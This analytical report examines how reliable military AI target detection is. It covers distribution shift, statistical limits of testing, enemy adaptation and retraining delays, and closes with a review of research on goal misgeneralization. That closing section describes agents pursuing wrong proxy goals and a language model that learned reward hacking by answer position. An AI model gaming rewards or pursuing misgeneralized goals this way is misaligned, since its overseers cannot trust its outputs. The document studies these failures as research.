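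Selecting models by test score can also make them look better than they are. According to the review, the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. The review does not describe how. If testers pick the highest scorers from a large field, some of those scores will be high by luck. Suppose 1,500 algorithms are all 60% accurate and each is tested on 100 images. The best score would probably be in the mid-70s, but the algorithm that earned it would still be only 60% accurate in use, even if conditions did not change. A second test on new images would reveal the inflated score.

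Newer accuracy figures are hard to find. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer, reports that the software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. It says that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but does not give the share of detections that are correct. The improvement may well be real, and the figures for snow may no longer describe Maven, but outsiders cannot check how much of the gap has closed.

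Evidence about weapons that find their own targets is also mixed. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, as saying that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets and works best in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Ukraine's defence ministry gives a figure of 70% for the system that analyses its drone video. Both figures could be right, because the systems differ and the targets probably do too.

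Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the American drones she investigated. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drones, and the adapted versions could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone also held the work back, so distribution shift cannot explain all of the failure.

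### Image classifiers and safety standards in 2020

An accuracy of 60%, or even 84%, is far below what engineers demand of a brake or an autopilot, a gap Lohn measured in 2020. Many industries grade critical functions by *safety integrity level*, roughly a tolerable failure rate, and set stricter levels where a failure would do more harm. In aviation, the levels range from about one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion hours.

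The best image classifiers at the time correctly named the object in a little under 90% of photographs on the first guess. With five guesses, their accuracy was in the high 90s. These scores came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with test images from the same source as the training images. Even so, an error rate above 1% per use met only the lowest grade in a general industrial standard for equipment used occasionally.

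Continuous use demands much higher accuracy. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, the classifier could make only one mistake in 36 million images, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. A classifier that gets 12% of images wrong would make more than four million mistakes in that time. Lohn concluded that AI's poor reliability was a more immediate problem than the difficulty of testing it.

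The calculation somewhat overstates how often video systems fail, because a tracker that misses a tank in one frame may find it a tenth of a second later. Lohn also acknowledged that the standards apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts. Designers can add a second sensor, let a person intervene, or restrict a car to sunny places. The last measure is harder to apply to weapons than the other two, because an army cannot count on choosing the weather.

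Lohn then examined the common belief that neural networks do well up to some boundary and collapse beyond it. He degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. He ran five existing networks on the degraded images without retraining them. Accuracy generally declined gradually, although some declines were steep. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same share of the image.

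He did not test people on these photographs, but he cited a comparison for speech. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, a program called Deep Speech 2 got 5.2% of words wrong and human listeners got 5.8% wrong. With real background noise, the program's errors rose to 21.6% and the listeners' to 11.8%. About half of the program's errors in noise therefore reflected difficulties that people shared. The rest reflected a weakness that nobody could have predicted from the clear recordings, where the program did better than people.

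The results on photographs are another reason to doubt that a better laboratory score means better performance in the field. One network, Inception, coped comparatively well with noise but badly with changes in brightness. Two networks from the VGG family coped comparatively well with brightness. A navy choosing a network for use at dusk would need to know how each one handles changes in brightness, which a ranking on clean photographs would not show.

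All five networks are old now. Lohn cited early evidence that larger models, pretraining and a technique called self-attention would make networks more robust, and today's leading general models have all three, so his figures are best read as a record of older networks. His complaint that testers rarely measure performance outside the training distribution still seems to hold, judging by how little the published accounts of Maven report about it.

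### What a clean run of trials proves

Testers can calculate how much a successful series of trials proves. If a weapon fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that

failure rate < 3/n, approximately.

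If a system completes 300 trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1%. With one failure in *n* trials, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so testers who see a single failure need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

The same rule works for hours of operation, and it shows why testing alone cannot establish the stricter aviation levels.

| Aviation level | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free operation needed |
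|---|---|---|
| **D** | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
| **C** | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| **B** | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| **A** | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

Lohn gives weapons targeting as an example of a function at levels C and D, and missile launch as one at levels A and B. Running 100 copies at once would cut the 34 years to four months, but no test fleet could reach level A. For ordinary software, certifiers make up for the limits of testing by reading the code. They cannot do this for a neural network, so they must rely more on the trials.

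The trials, in turn, only limit the failure rate in the conditions they sampled. Suppose a share *s* of a weapon's engagements takes place in conditions that the trials left out. The weapon might fail every time there, so the limit for the whole war becomes

(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*.

If *s* is 10%, the limit after 300 clean trials is 10.9% instead of 1%, and after a million it is still 10%. However many trials Simpson's recogniser had passed at an oblique angle, the Air Force would have learned nothing about how it performed from above.

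The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose testers make 300 passes over the same ten vehicles in the same light, and every pass over a given vehicle gives the same result. They have effectively run ten trials, and the limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

Lohn wanted certifiers to test systems outside the training distribution. He proposed a new kind of safety level that would require them to sort conditions by distance from the training data, estimate how often the system would encounter each kind, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. The distances could be statistical measures or plain descriptions such as "somewhat" and "very far" out of distribution.

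The overall failure rate would still depend on the mix of conditions, just as the vehicle detector's accuracy depended on the share of snow. Tests can measure the failure rate in each kind of condition, but somebody has to forecast how often each kind will occur.

In civilian life, a forecast of the conditions a model will meet may be fairly stable. Lohn remarked that snow will not change the way it falls just to interfere with a model. An enemy will change conditions for that purpose, so a cautious planner might give more weight to the failure rate in the worst conditions than to the average, at least for conditions that an enemy could easily create.

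These tests require people and equipment. A Royal Australian Air Force teaching note on Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in Iran, reports experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify rapidly changing AI systems independently. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argues that a single test before deployment no longer suits generative models, because they do many tasks and change constantly. If new versions need fresh tests, as Vasankari argued, the sample size *n* returns to zero with each version.

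### Reliability of current general models

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than any Lohn tested, so they might be expected to avoid such errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. An intelligence analyst might similarly want to know how many vehicles in an image have their engines running.

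The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when only one of four attempts had to be correct. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants, their average fell to 86%. The models evidently could answer the questions, but not reliably. A soldier would gain little from the extra attempts without already knowing which of the four answers was right.

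Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This is a problem for military users because so much of their work is recognising things in images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

An error rate of 2% to 4% per try would put the best models in the same lowest grade for occasional use as the classifiers of 2020. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. The exam therefore has more questions that models tend to get wrong than ordinary work does. It was also not designed to measure distribution shift on a battlefield. But a model that answers one question correctly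 and fails a close variant has a mild form of the weakness that distribution shift exposes, and a test with only one of the two variants could miss it.

*EarthRecord* (2026) is closer to military work because it tests models on questions about four decades of satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5, the most consistent, was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and had mixed results on 13. Among leading models, 13.7% of results on mapping questions were mixed, compared with 4.6% on questions they could compute from recorded variables.

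These counts show that the model's errors are not independent across repeated runs. About 89% of its individual answers were right. If they had been independent, it would have answered 70% of the questions correctly all three times (0.89³). The actual figure was 85%, because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would therefore raise its accuracy by only about one point, to 90%. A tester also learns much less from three runs on one image than from one run on each of three images.

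Smaller models do worse, and a small drone may only have room for a small model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same satellite questions correctly 62% of the time, and it was right all three times on only 41% of them. Taking the majority of its three answers to each question would raise its accuracy to 67%.

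## Whether retraining can keep pace with an adapting enemy

An enemy in war will try to make the models fail, which nobody did with the satellite images in those tests. If he notices that tanks under one kind of netting survive, he will put the same netting on the rest. Engineers can photograph the netting and retrain the detector, but he may have switched to something else before the new version reaches the front. How much retraining helps depends largely on how often the enemy changes his methods and how long the army takes to field an updated detector.

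### Changes chosen to defeat the model

Unlike the weather, an enemy can exploit a detector's weaknesses deliberately. Suppose a detector faces five kinds of camouflage and recognises tanks under them 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 40% of the time. If crews picked their camouflage at random, its average accuracy would be 81%. An enemy who has found out which kind works best will use only the fifth, and accuracy will fall to 40%. If engineers then raise that figure to 90%, the enemy's existing camouflage can reduce accuracy only to 88%, which gives him a reason to invent a sixth kind.

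An enemy can adapt to a model without stealing or understanding it, because crews can copy whatever the surviving vehicles had in common. Netting and paint change how a target looks, decoys reduce the share of objects in view that are real, and jamming can cut off a drone's video or position signal. Changing tactics can also work. If tanks start moving singly at night, a detector trained on daytime columns loses much of what it relied on.

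There are also limits to how far the enemy can adapt. Too much netting can stop a tank's turret from turning, which leaves the tank of little use. Many of these changes would also happen even if no machine learning were used, since netting hides a tank from human eyes as well.

Cybersecurity is a similar contest with much better public records. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) explains that malware, or malicious software, changes because its writers make money by evading detection. SoumniBot, a malicious Android program, scrambles a file that many detectors read, in which an app declares its components and permissions. CSET's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* warns that attackers will exploit whatever compromises defenders make between accuracy and robustness, so a defence has to survive an evolving campaign, not only a single attack.

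### Decay rates and shelf life

RAND studied this contest for the US Air Force in a companion volume to its work on aircraft parts. In *Distributional Shift in Cybersecurity Datasets*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined two common tasks, detecting network intruders and identifying malware. They found distribution shift in the datasets for both and concluded that it can significantly limit how well AI performs these tasks.

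They recommend a *segmentation test* for any AI-based cybersecurity system. In a typical test of this kind, engineers sort their records by date, train a model on an early period and measure its accuracy on each later one. Shuffling the records first, as many ordinary tests do, would give the model examples from every period and hide the decline. From the results, engineers can estimate a *data decay rate* and then a *shelf life*, the time until the system needs complete retraining. If accuracy falls steadily,

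shelf life = (accuracy when new − lowest acceptable accuracy) / accuracy lost per week.

A detector that starts at 95%, loses one point a week and must stay above 85% would last ten weeks.

Steier and colleagues also recommend the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which needs no labels. It compares old and new data on one feature, such as the size of messages on a network. For each size *x*, let F_old(x) be the share of old messages no larger than *x*, and F_new(x) the same share of new ones. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

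D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 60% of old messages are no larger than 500 bytes but only 45% of new ones are, *D* is at least 0.15. With 1,000 messages in each sample, *D* would exceed 0.06 by chance only about one time in 20, so the traffic has very probably changed.

Sample size affects what the test can detect. With 100,000 messages on each side, a gap of 0.01 would set it off, though a change that small may do no harm. With 20 on each side, the gap would have to exceed 0.4. The test also looks at only one feature at a time. VentureBeat describes a network where traffic volume and packet size normally rise and fall together, and losing that link could be a sign of stealthy data theft. If the link disappeared but each feature kept its old distribution, the test would not detect the change. Like any alarm that works without labels, it would also miss the civilian truck that now carries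 missiles.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured decay over a longer period. They collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and trained four kinds of detector on apps from the first two years. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught (*r*) with the share of alarms that are correct (*p*):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

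The detector that did best on familiar data had these results:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2013–14** | 97.5% | under 2% | 2.7% |
| **2016–17** | 59.5% | 51% | 1.9% |
| **2018–25** | 47.2% | 64% | 1.3% |

The detectors' F1 fell by 38 points over roughly three years, or about 13 points a year, and then by 12 points over roughly five years, or 2.4 a year. An organisation that could tolerate a loss of 10 points could use a detector for about nine months at the early rate and about four years at the later one. The decline was uneven. The detectors did much worse in 2017 than in 2016, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. On an older collection of apps, the same kind of detector fell from 86% to 67% and then levelled off.

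How long a model appears to stay accurate depends heavily on which years are used to test it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this "temporal luck" and recommends averaging results over many starting dates. Across different dates, one well-known detector averaged 0.72 on a score that summarises performance over time, and a neural-network version of it averaged 0.70. Their scores typically varied by 0.06 and 0.10 respectively, so a single test could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. An army in the first months of a war has very few starting dates to average over, whereas malware researchers have years of them.

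Malware researchers get labels far more easily than soldiers do. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the cases in between. Armies have no comparable way to label burning vehicles. Haque and colleagues' figures are good evidence that a detector can decay badly when its opponents adapt, but a poor basis for estimating how many weeks a tank detector would last.

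### The shortage of recent data

Steier and colleagues found that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. If data must be recent to be useful, engineers have to discard much of what they have collected, and the smaller training set limits how well the system can perform.

An invented example shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose engineers train on the last *W* weeks of data. Having too few examples adds 20/√W points of error, and old examples add one point for each week of their average age, which is W/2. The total is

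error = 20/√W + W/2.

Training on one week of data gives about 21 points of error, and training on a full year gives 29. The error is lowest, at 11 points, with about seven weeks of data. If the enemy starts changing twice as fast, so that each week of age adds two points of error, the best window shrinks to under five weeks and the error rises to 14. Faster computers would not reduce that error, but collecting more examples per week would, which is one reason to value a collection system as large as Ukraine's.

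Engineers could instead keep all the old data and add the new. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested this on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Detectors retrained on all the data up to a given year did better on later years than detectors that were not retrained. But as the time gap grew, they were still less accurate than detectors tested on apps from their own training year. The researchers suggest that old examples make learning more stable but may dilute what the model learns about recent threats.

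The researchers also altered the features of the test apps to fool the detectors. Detectors generally coped worse with these alterations as they aged, and in several cases their accuracy fell faster on altered apps than on ordinary ones. This matters to an army because a detector may become easier to deceive as it becomes less accurate. The effect varied with the type of feature and attack, however, and the researchers altered numerical descriptions of apps without checking that the apps would still run. A real attacker has to keep the app working, just as the tank crew under its netting has to keep the tank usable.

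### A simple model of the delay

The following model is an illustration, and its accuracy figures are invented. Suppose the enemy changes his methods every *T* weeks, and a retrained detector reaches the troops *R* weeks after each change. The detector is right 90% of the time when it is current and 40% when it is stale. As long as *R* is less than *T*, it is stale for a share R/T of the time, so

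average accuracy = 90 − 50 × R/T.

With *T* = 6 and *R* = 2, the average is about 73%. Cutting *R* to one week raises it to 82%.

Once the retraining time *R* exceeds the time *T* between enemy changes, each update arrives after the enemy has changed again, and accuracy stays at 40%. Cutting retraining time from a year to three months would therefore not improve the detector's accuracy against an enemy who changes every six weeks.

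Experiments on retraining can leave out this delay. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares a model trained once, on the first batch of malware, with a model retrained for every batch. The training and test examples for each retrained model come from the same batch, as if *R* were zero. This is a sensible way to find out the most that retraining could achieve, but an army would achieve less because of the delay.

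### Retraining times in the US Navy and Ukraine

The US Navy has cut *R* for one task, recognising mines and other targets from uncrewed underwater vehicles, through Project AMMO. It began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. According to Domino, the software company that leads the work, retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days, and the time to install a new model on the vehicles fell from 6 months to 6 days. If one step follows the other, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days.

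Other accounts give somewhat different times. Defense and Munitions reported two weeks for each step, apparently at an earlier stage. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes an exercise in autumn 2023 in which model updates took a few days instead of six months. The Navy was satisfied enough to continue with a $16.5 million award, which Axios reported in *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

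These figures all measure speed. None of the accounts gives the models' accuracy before and after an update, although a Navy officer quoted by Verdict said that the new models had trained against an "expanded threat environment". Mines are also a fairly easy test of whether retraining can keep up. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Latent AI, another contractor, that the AI has to adapt both to different seabeds and to constantly changing enemy tactics. The seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, but neither changes in response to the Navy's models, and a mine already laid cannot change its shape. Twelve days may be ample time to adapt a model to a new sea but too long for some contests on land.

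Ukraine seems to work faster still. The retired US general David Petraeus told an interviewer that its drone makers update software in less than a week and hardware every few weeks (Fortune, 2026). *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that developers improved Ukraine's Delta system while units were fighting with it, and delivered updates in days. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles across the country's defence industry that shrank from years to weeks or even days. These reports show that Ukraine can deliver code quickly, which fast retraining requires. But a software update may only repair a radio link or add a button to a map, and the reports don't show how long it takes to gather and label examples of something new.

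### The pace of change in Ukraine

The most useful estimate of *T* comes from Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA. According to CEPA, a think tank, he surveyed the war one summer and concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences against them on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at usually a few months and sometimes a few weeks. The cycle has continued since. Brull (2026), who runs a materials company, wrote in summer 2026 that each side's drone innovations had prompted the other to respond. For example, Ukrainian reconnaissance drones led Russia to develop jamming and short-range air defence.

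Putting these times into the model gives a rough idea of what they imply:

| Retraining time (*R*) | Enemy changes every 2 weeks | Enemy changes every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Navy before AMMO: 18 months** | 40% | 40% |
| **AMMO, slower figures: 4 weeks** | 40% | 75% |
| **AMMO, faster figures: 12 days** | 47% | 83% |
| **Ukrainian software update: 1 week** | 65% | 86% |

The table combines figures from an American mine-hunting programme with figures from a war fought largely by drones, so it cannot be used to predict the accuracy of any real system. It does show that Bendett's range is too wide to settle whether retraining can keep pace. If the enemy adapts every three months, the faster programmes would keep a detector current most of the time. If the enemy adapts every two weeks, a detector that takes 12 days to update would be out of date for six days in every seven.

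The cycle Bendett described is also an imperfect measure of *T*. A new radio may defeat a jammer but leave a vehicle detector unaffected, because the vehicles look the same. Conversely, a crew can change its netting in an afternoon without anyone recording an innovation. Some changes follow no cycle. SpaceX, an American company, blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the block was soon weakening Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines. Russian forces began looking for substitutes. A Ukrainian model trained to predict Russian strikes from January's records could have gone out of date within days of the block.

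Armies can also build equipment that needs fewer updates. Ukrainian radio-control systems for small drones switch channels automatically and let pilots change frequencies, and they have resisted Russian jamming remarkably well, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. The radios work across a range of frequencies, so they don't need an update each time the jamming moves to another one. An enemy could in theory predict the switching pattern and send false signals, but Russia seems better at drowning out signals than at faking them. A detector that can find targets under many kinds of camouflage netting would have the same advantage over one that needs an update for each kind.

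### Noticing the change and labelling it

The model assumes that retraining starts as soon as the enemy changes, but engineers can start only when somebody notices the change. If noticing takes *N* weeks, the detector is stale for *N* + *R* weeks out of every *T*. With *T* = 6 and *R* = 2, a two-week delay in noticing lowers the average from 73% to 57%, and a four-week delay means the detector is always stale.

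A fall in accuracy from 90% to 40% is easy to notice if somebody checks the detector's answers. If a unit investigates whenever at least three of the last five checked answers are wrong, a current detector would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, and a stale one 68% of the time. A unit that can check five answers a day would probably notice the fall within a day or two. If it can reach only one wreck a week to check an answer, collecting five takes most of a six-week cycle.

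Without checks, users can misjudge whether a model is still working. In the malware experiment, the detector flagged fewer harmless apps as it aged but missed far more malware, so a user who judged it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving. Similarly, a tank detector produces fewer alerts when crews find good camouflage, and an officer may wrongly conclude that no tanks are there. According to Domino, the Navy had no way to monitor its deployed underwater models at scale before Project AMMO. The project also relies on vehicles that come back with new data. If a vehicle failed to detect a mine and hit it, the Navy would probably never recover its recording, which would have been the most useful one for retraining.

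Labelling adds further delay. *FARM* (2026), a system for sorting malware into families, waits for at least 100 examples of a new family before it retrains, because an update based on a handful could make the model unstable. In the meantime, it compares new samples with the few it has, a form of few-shot learning. If a new Russian decoy appeared in 20 usable images a week, the same rule would delay retraining by five weeks. An army could set a lower threshold and accept a cruder model, which would be reasonable if the alternative was a detector that always misclassified the decoy.

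Engineers can also label more selectively. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines *active learning*, in which the software picks the examples most useful for an expert to label, with *semi-supervised learning*, which also uses unlabelled examples. The best combinations came closer to the results of labelling everything. This saves time for experts, who are scarce in any war, but it cannot help when nobody can find out what was under a camouflage net.

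Mistaken labels could make an update worse than the model it replaces. If analysts label a convincing inflatable tank as a real one, the new detector will learn to classify inflatables of that type as tanks. An enemy who knew his opponent retrained every week would have an extra reason to put decoys where drones could film them.

### Testing and delivering each update

Every new version needs testing, and thorough testing can use up the time saved by fast training. If labelled images of the new decoy arrive at 100 a week, collecting the roughly 460 needed to measure accuracy to within two percentage points takes almost five weeks. With two more weeks for retraining, the total exceeds a six-week cycle.

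A quicker test may be good enough. With only 50 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, which is precise enough to distinguish a working update from one that is still right only 40% of the time. Engineers can also check the update against thousands of stored, labeled images of familiar targets. Neither check would reveal a rare but disastrous error, such as mistaking one type of ambulance for a launcher. An army might accept that risk where an analyst checks the output, but probably not in a weapon that fires by itself.

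Kreps argues that when an army fields systems faster, its soldiers train on fewer scenarios and there is less time to test the systems under jamming or with false signals. Carmakers feed data from the road into continuous testing and improvement, and a National Academies study concluded that the US Air Force could learn from them. But Federal News Network reports that major differences keep their methods from transferring directly to defence. One obvious difference is that a car company's fleet sends back data from ordinary driving every day, whereas an air force in peacetime sees little of the enemy it is preparing for.

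The update then has to reach the machines. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* lists connectivity among the needs of the Navy's expeditionary forces. An infantry unit under heavy jamming may be as isolated as a submerged vehicle. Suppose that, with *T* = 6, half of an army's drones receive an update three weeks after the enemy changes and the other half after six weeks. The first half average 65% and the second half 40%. Headquarters might announce in week three that the problem was solved, even though half of its drones would keep attacking decoys until week six.

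Steier and colleagues addressed their advice mainly to headquarters and other large organisations that have the computing power to update their systems regularly. An infantry company can't run segmentation tests, so it depends on someone further from the front to tell it when its detector is out of date.

### Old tricks and lost skills

A network that trains only on new examples can lose the ability to recognise old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Haque and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in malware detectors. A tank detector that trained for a month only on netted vehicles might become worse at finding bare ones. An enemy could exploit this by returning to a method he had abandoned, which is much easier than inventing another.

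The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored old examples into each round of training, and the malware work found that it helped. Replay brings back the dilemma about recent data, because the stored examples may dilute the new ones. But if the enemy has four kinds of camouflage and the detector remembers all four, the enemy can no longer win by rotating them and needs a new idea for each further change. In the model, this makes *T* longer. This lasting gain is the best argument for continual retraining, and the argument holds better for netting, which has a limited number of practical designs, than for an opponent's plans.

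The model also assumes that the enemy changes on a fixed schedule, whatever the army does. He may instead wait until an update has made his camouflage useless and only then start work on something else. If that takes him *T* weeks, each full cycle lasts R + T weeks, and

average accuracy = (40R + 90T) / (R + T).

With *T* = 2 and *R* = 6, this version gives 52.5%, compared with 40% in the original model, because the detector works for two weeks after every update. The sequence Brull describes, in which each innovation prompts a reply, fits this version better. Slow retraining would then still help somewhat. But an enemy with several designs in reserve could introduce the next one as soon as the last one failed, and the detector would rarely be current.

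Fast retraining might also discourage the enemy from changing the appearance of his vehicles. Repainting 500 vehicles may be worthwhile if it gives eight weeks of protection, but probably not if it gives only four days. He would then save his changes for times when four days matter, such as the start of an offensive. A detector with excellent average performance over the year could therefore be out of date in the week its army needed it most.

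An army could try to get ahead by predicting the enemy's next change. The Strategist, a commentary site, argues that Ukraine has to forecast which technologies will work as well as keep up with the present cycle. Engineers can test ways of hiding their own tanks from their own detector, then train it on images of the tanks it missed. They could collect these images in peacetime and label them with certainty, since they would know where the tanks were. If they anticipated half of the enemy's changes, the average in the original example, with *T* = 6 and *R* = 2, would rise from 73% to about 82%, the same gain as from halving *R*.

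## Whether a wrong goal can be told from a lack of skill

Retraining may restore a lost skill but leave a wrong goal unchanged, so engineers need a way to tell the two failures apart. Researchers have done this in video games, where they can place the target anywhere. It is harder with language models, and harder still in war because the enemy controls where the target is.

### Experiments with coins and coloured spheres

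Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

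They counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, while an agent that missed the coin but reached the end had pursued the wrong goal. An agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so they also calculated how often it would have touched an invisible one, to get the score of an agent that ignores coins.

They then trained more agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and moving it in more levels helped further. The original levels had varied widely in layout, which taught the agent how to jump but not where to go. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another agent and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make it seek coins anywhere.

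The first agent's wrong goal was still unclear, because running right and running to the wall had been the same thing in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore built a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

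Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept losing points, although it could observe the losses, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

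The upside-down agent had lost its skill. The agent with the bad partner fits the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization because it could still cross the terrain and reach the spheres, but it used those abilities to follow its partner.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formula for telling the two failures apart. It compares the probability of a path if a goal-seeking agent produced it, p_agt, with the probability if a set of fixed reflexes did, p_dev:

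probability of an agent = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

On a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position scored 99.99%, and a path that wandered scored 7%. However, the researchers wrote these paths themselves to represent each failure, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes impossible as the worlds get larger.

Later work suggests that wrong goals can follow a consistent pattern and still be hard to guess. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. They scored every object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered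 more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. If drones behave the same way, one retrained to find silent radars might keep some of its bias toward transmitters.

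### Language models that could have answered

Shah and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown numbers, in which the model requested each unknown before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still generated the question "What's 6?" before the answer. Plaut therefore slightly overstated the case when he wrote, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, that to his knowledge researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games.

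Two papers from the summer of 2026 describe similar failures produced by training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, but it learned to choose answers by their position, and its behavior also changed on data outside its training.

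Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labelled "A" and refuses those labelled "B", and Bob does the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model must still have had the knowledge to answer the B questions, which rules out a loss of skill.

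In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions improved the model on 2025 but left it poor on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve it on 2027. An engineer who saw the model do poorly on each new year's questions would probably blame changes in the world and retrain it again. The researchers built the fault in deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises on its own.

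A language model can also fail because it does not fully use the skills it has, even when it is not pursuing another goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities when a task requires them to combine several. Most models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did not use them fully. Planning software might likewise recommend a poor route because it did not check a map it could read.

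The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent lacks a goal when it only lacks a skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against this by testing an agent's basic abilities before changing its surroundings. It found that the agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but that harder tasks affected it. Irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected it, and a decoy is a cue of this kind.

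### Image classifiers and the story of the tanks

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held back from training, then failed in the field. Somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Versions of the story disagree even about which photographs were sunny, and no documented original experiment is known, so it is best treated as a legend.

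Shah and colleagues cite two better-documented cases of the same fault. In the first, the makers of a classifier deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf was in snow. It then called an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow and a husky if it did not. In the second, a skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Shah and colleagues interpret both as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" and "detect rulers" as the wrong goals.

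One can object that an image classifier has no goal because it only turns a picture into a label. It does not seek out snow or work around obstacles, so calling snow its goal adds nothing to saying that it relied on snow. Researchers already describe this as relying on a *spurious correlation*, which is an ordinary error of generalization. Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of a goal, however, the classifier has one because it detects snow well.

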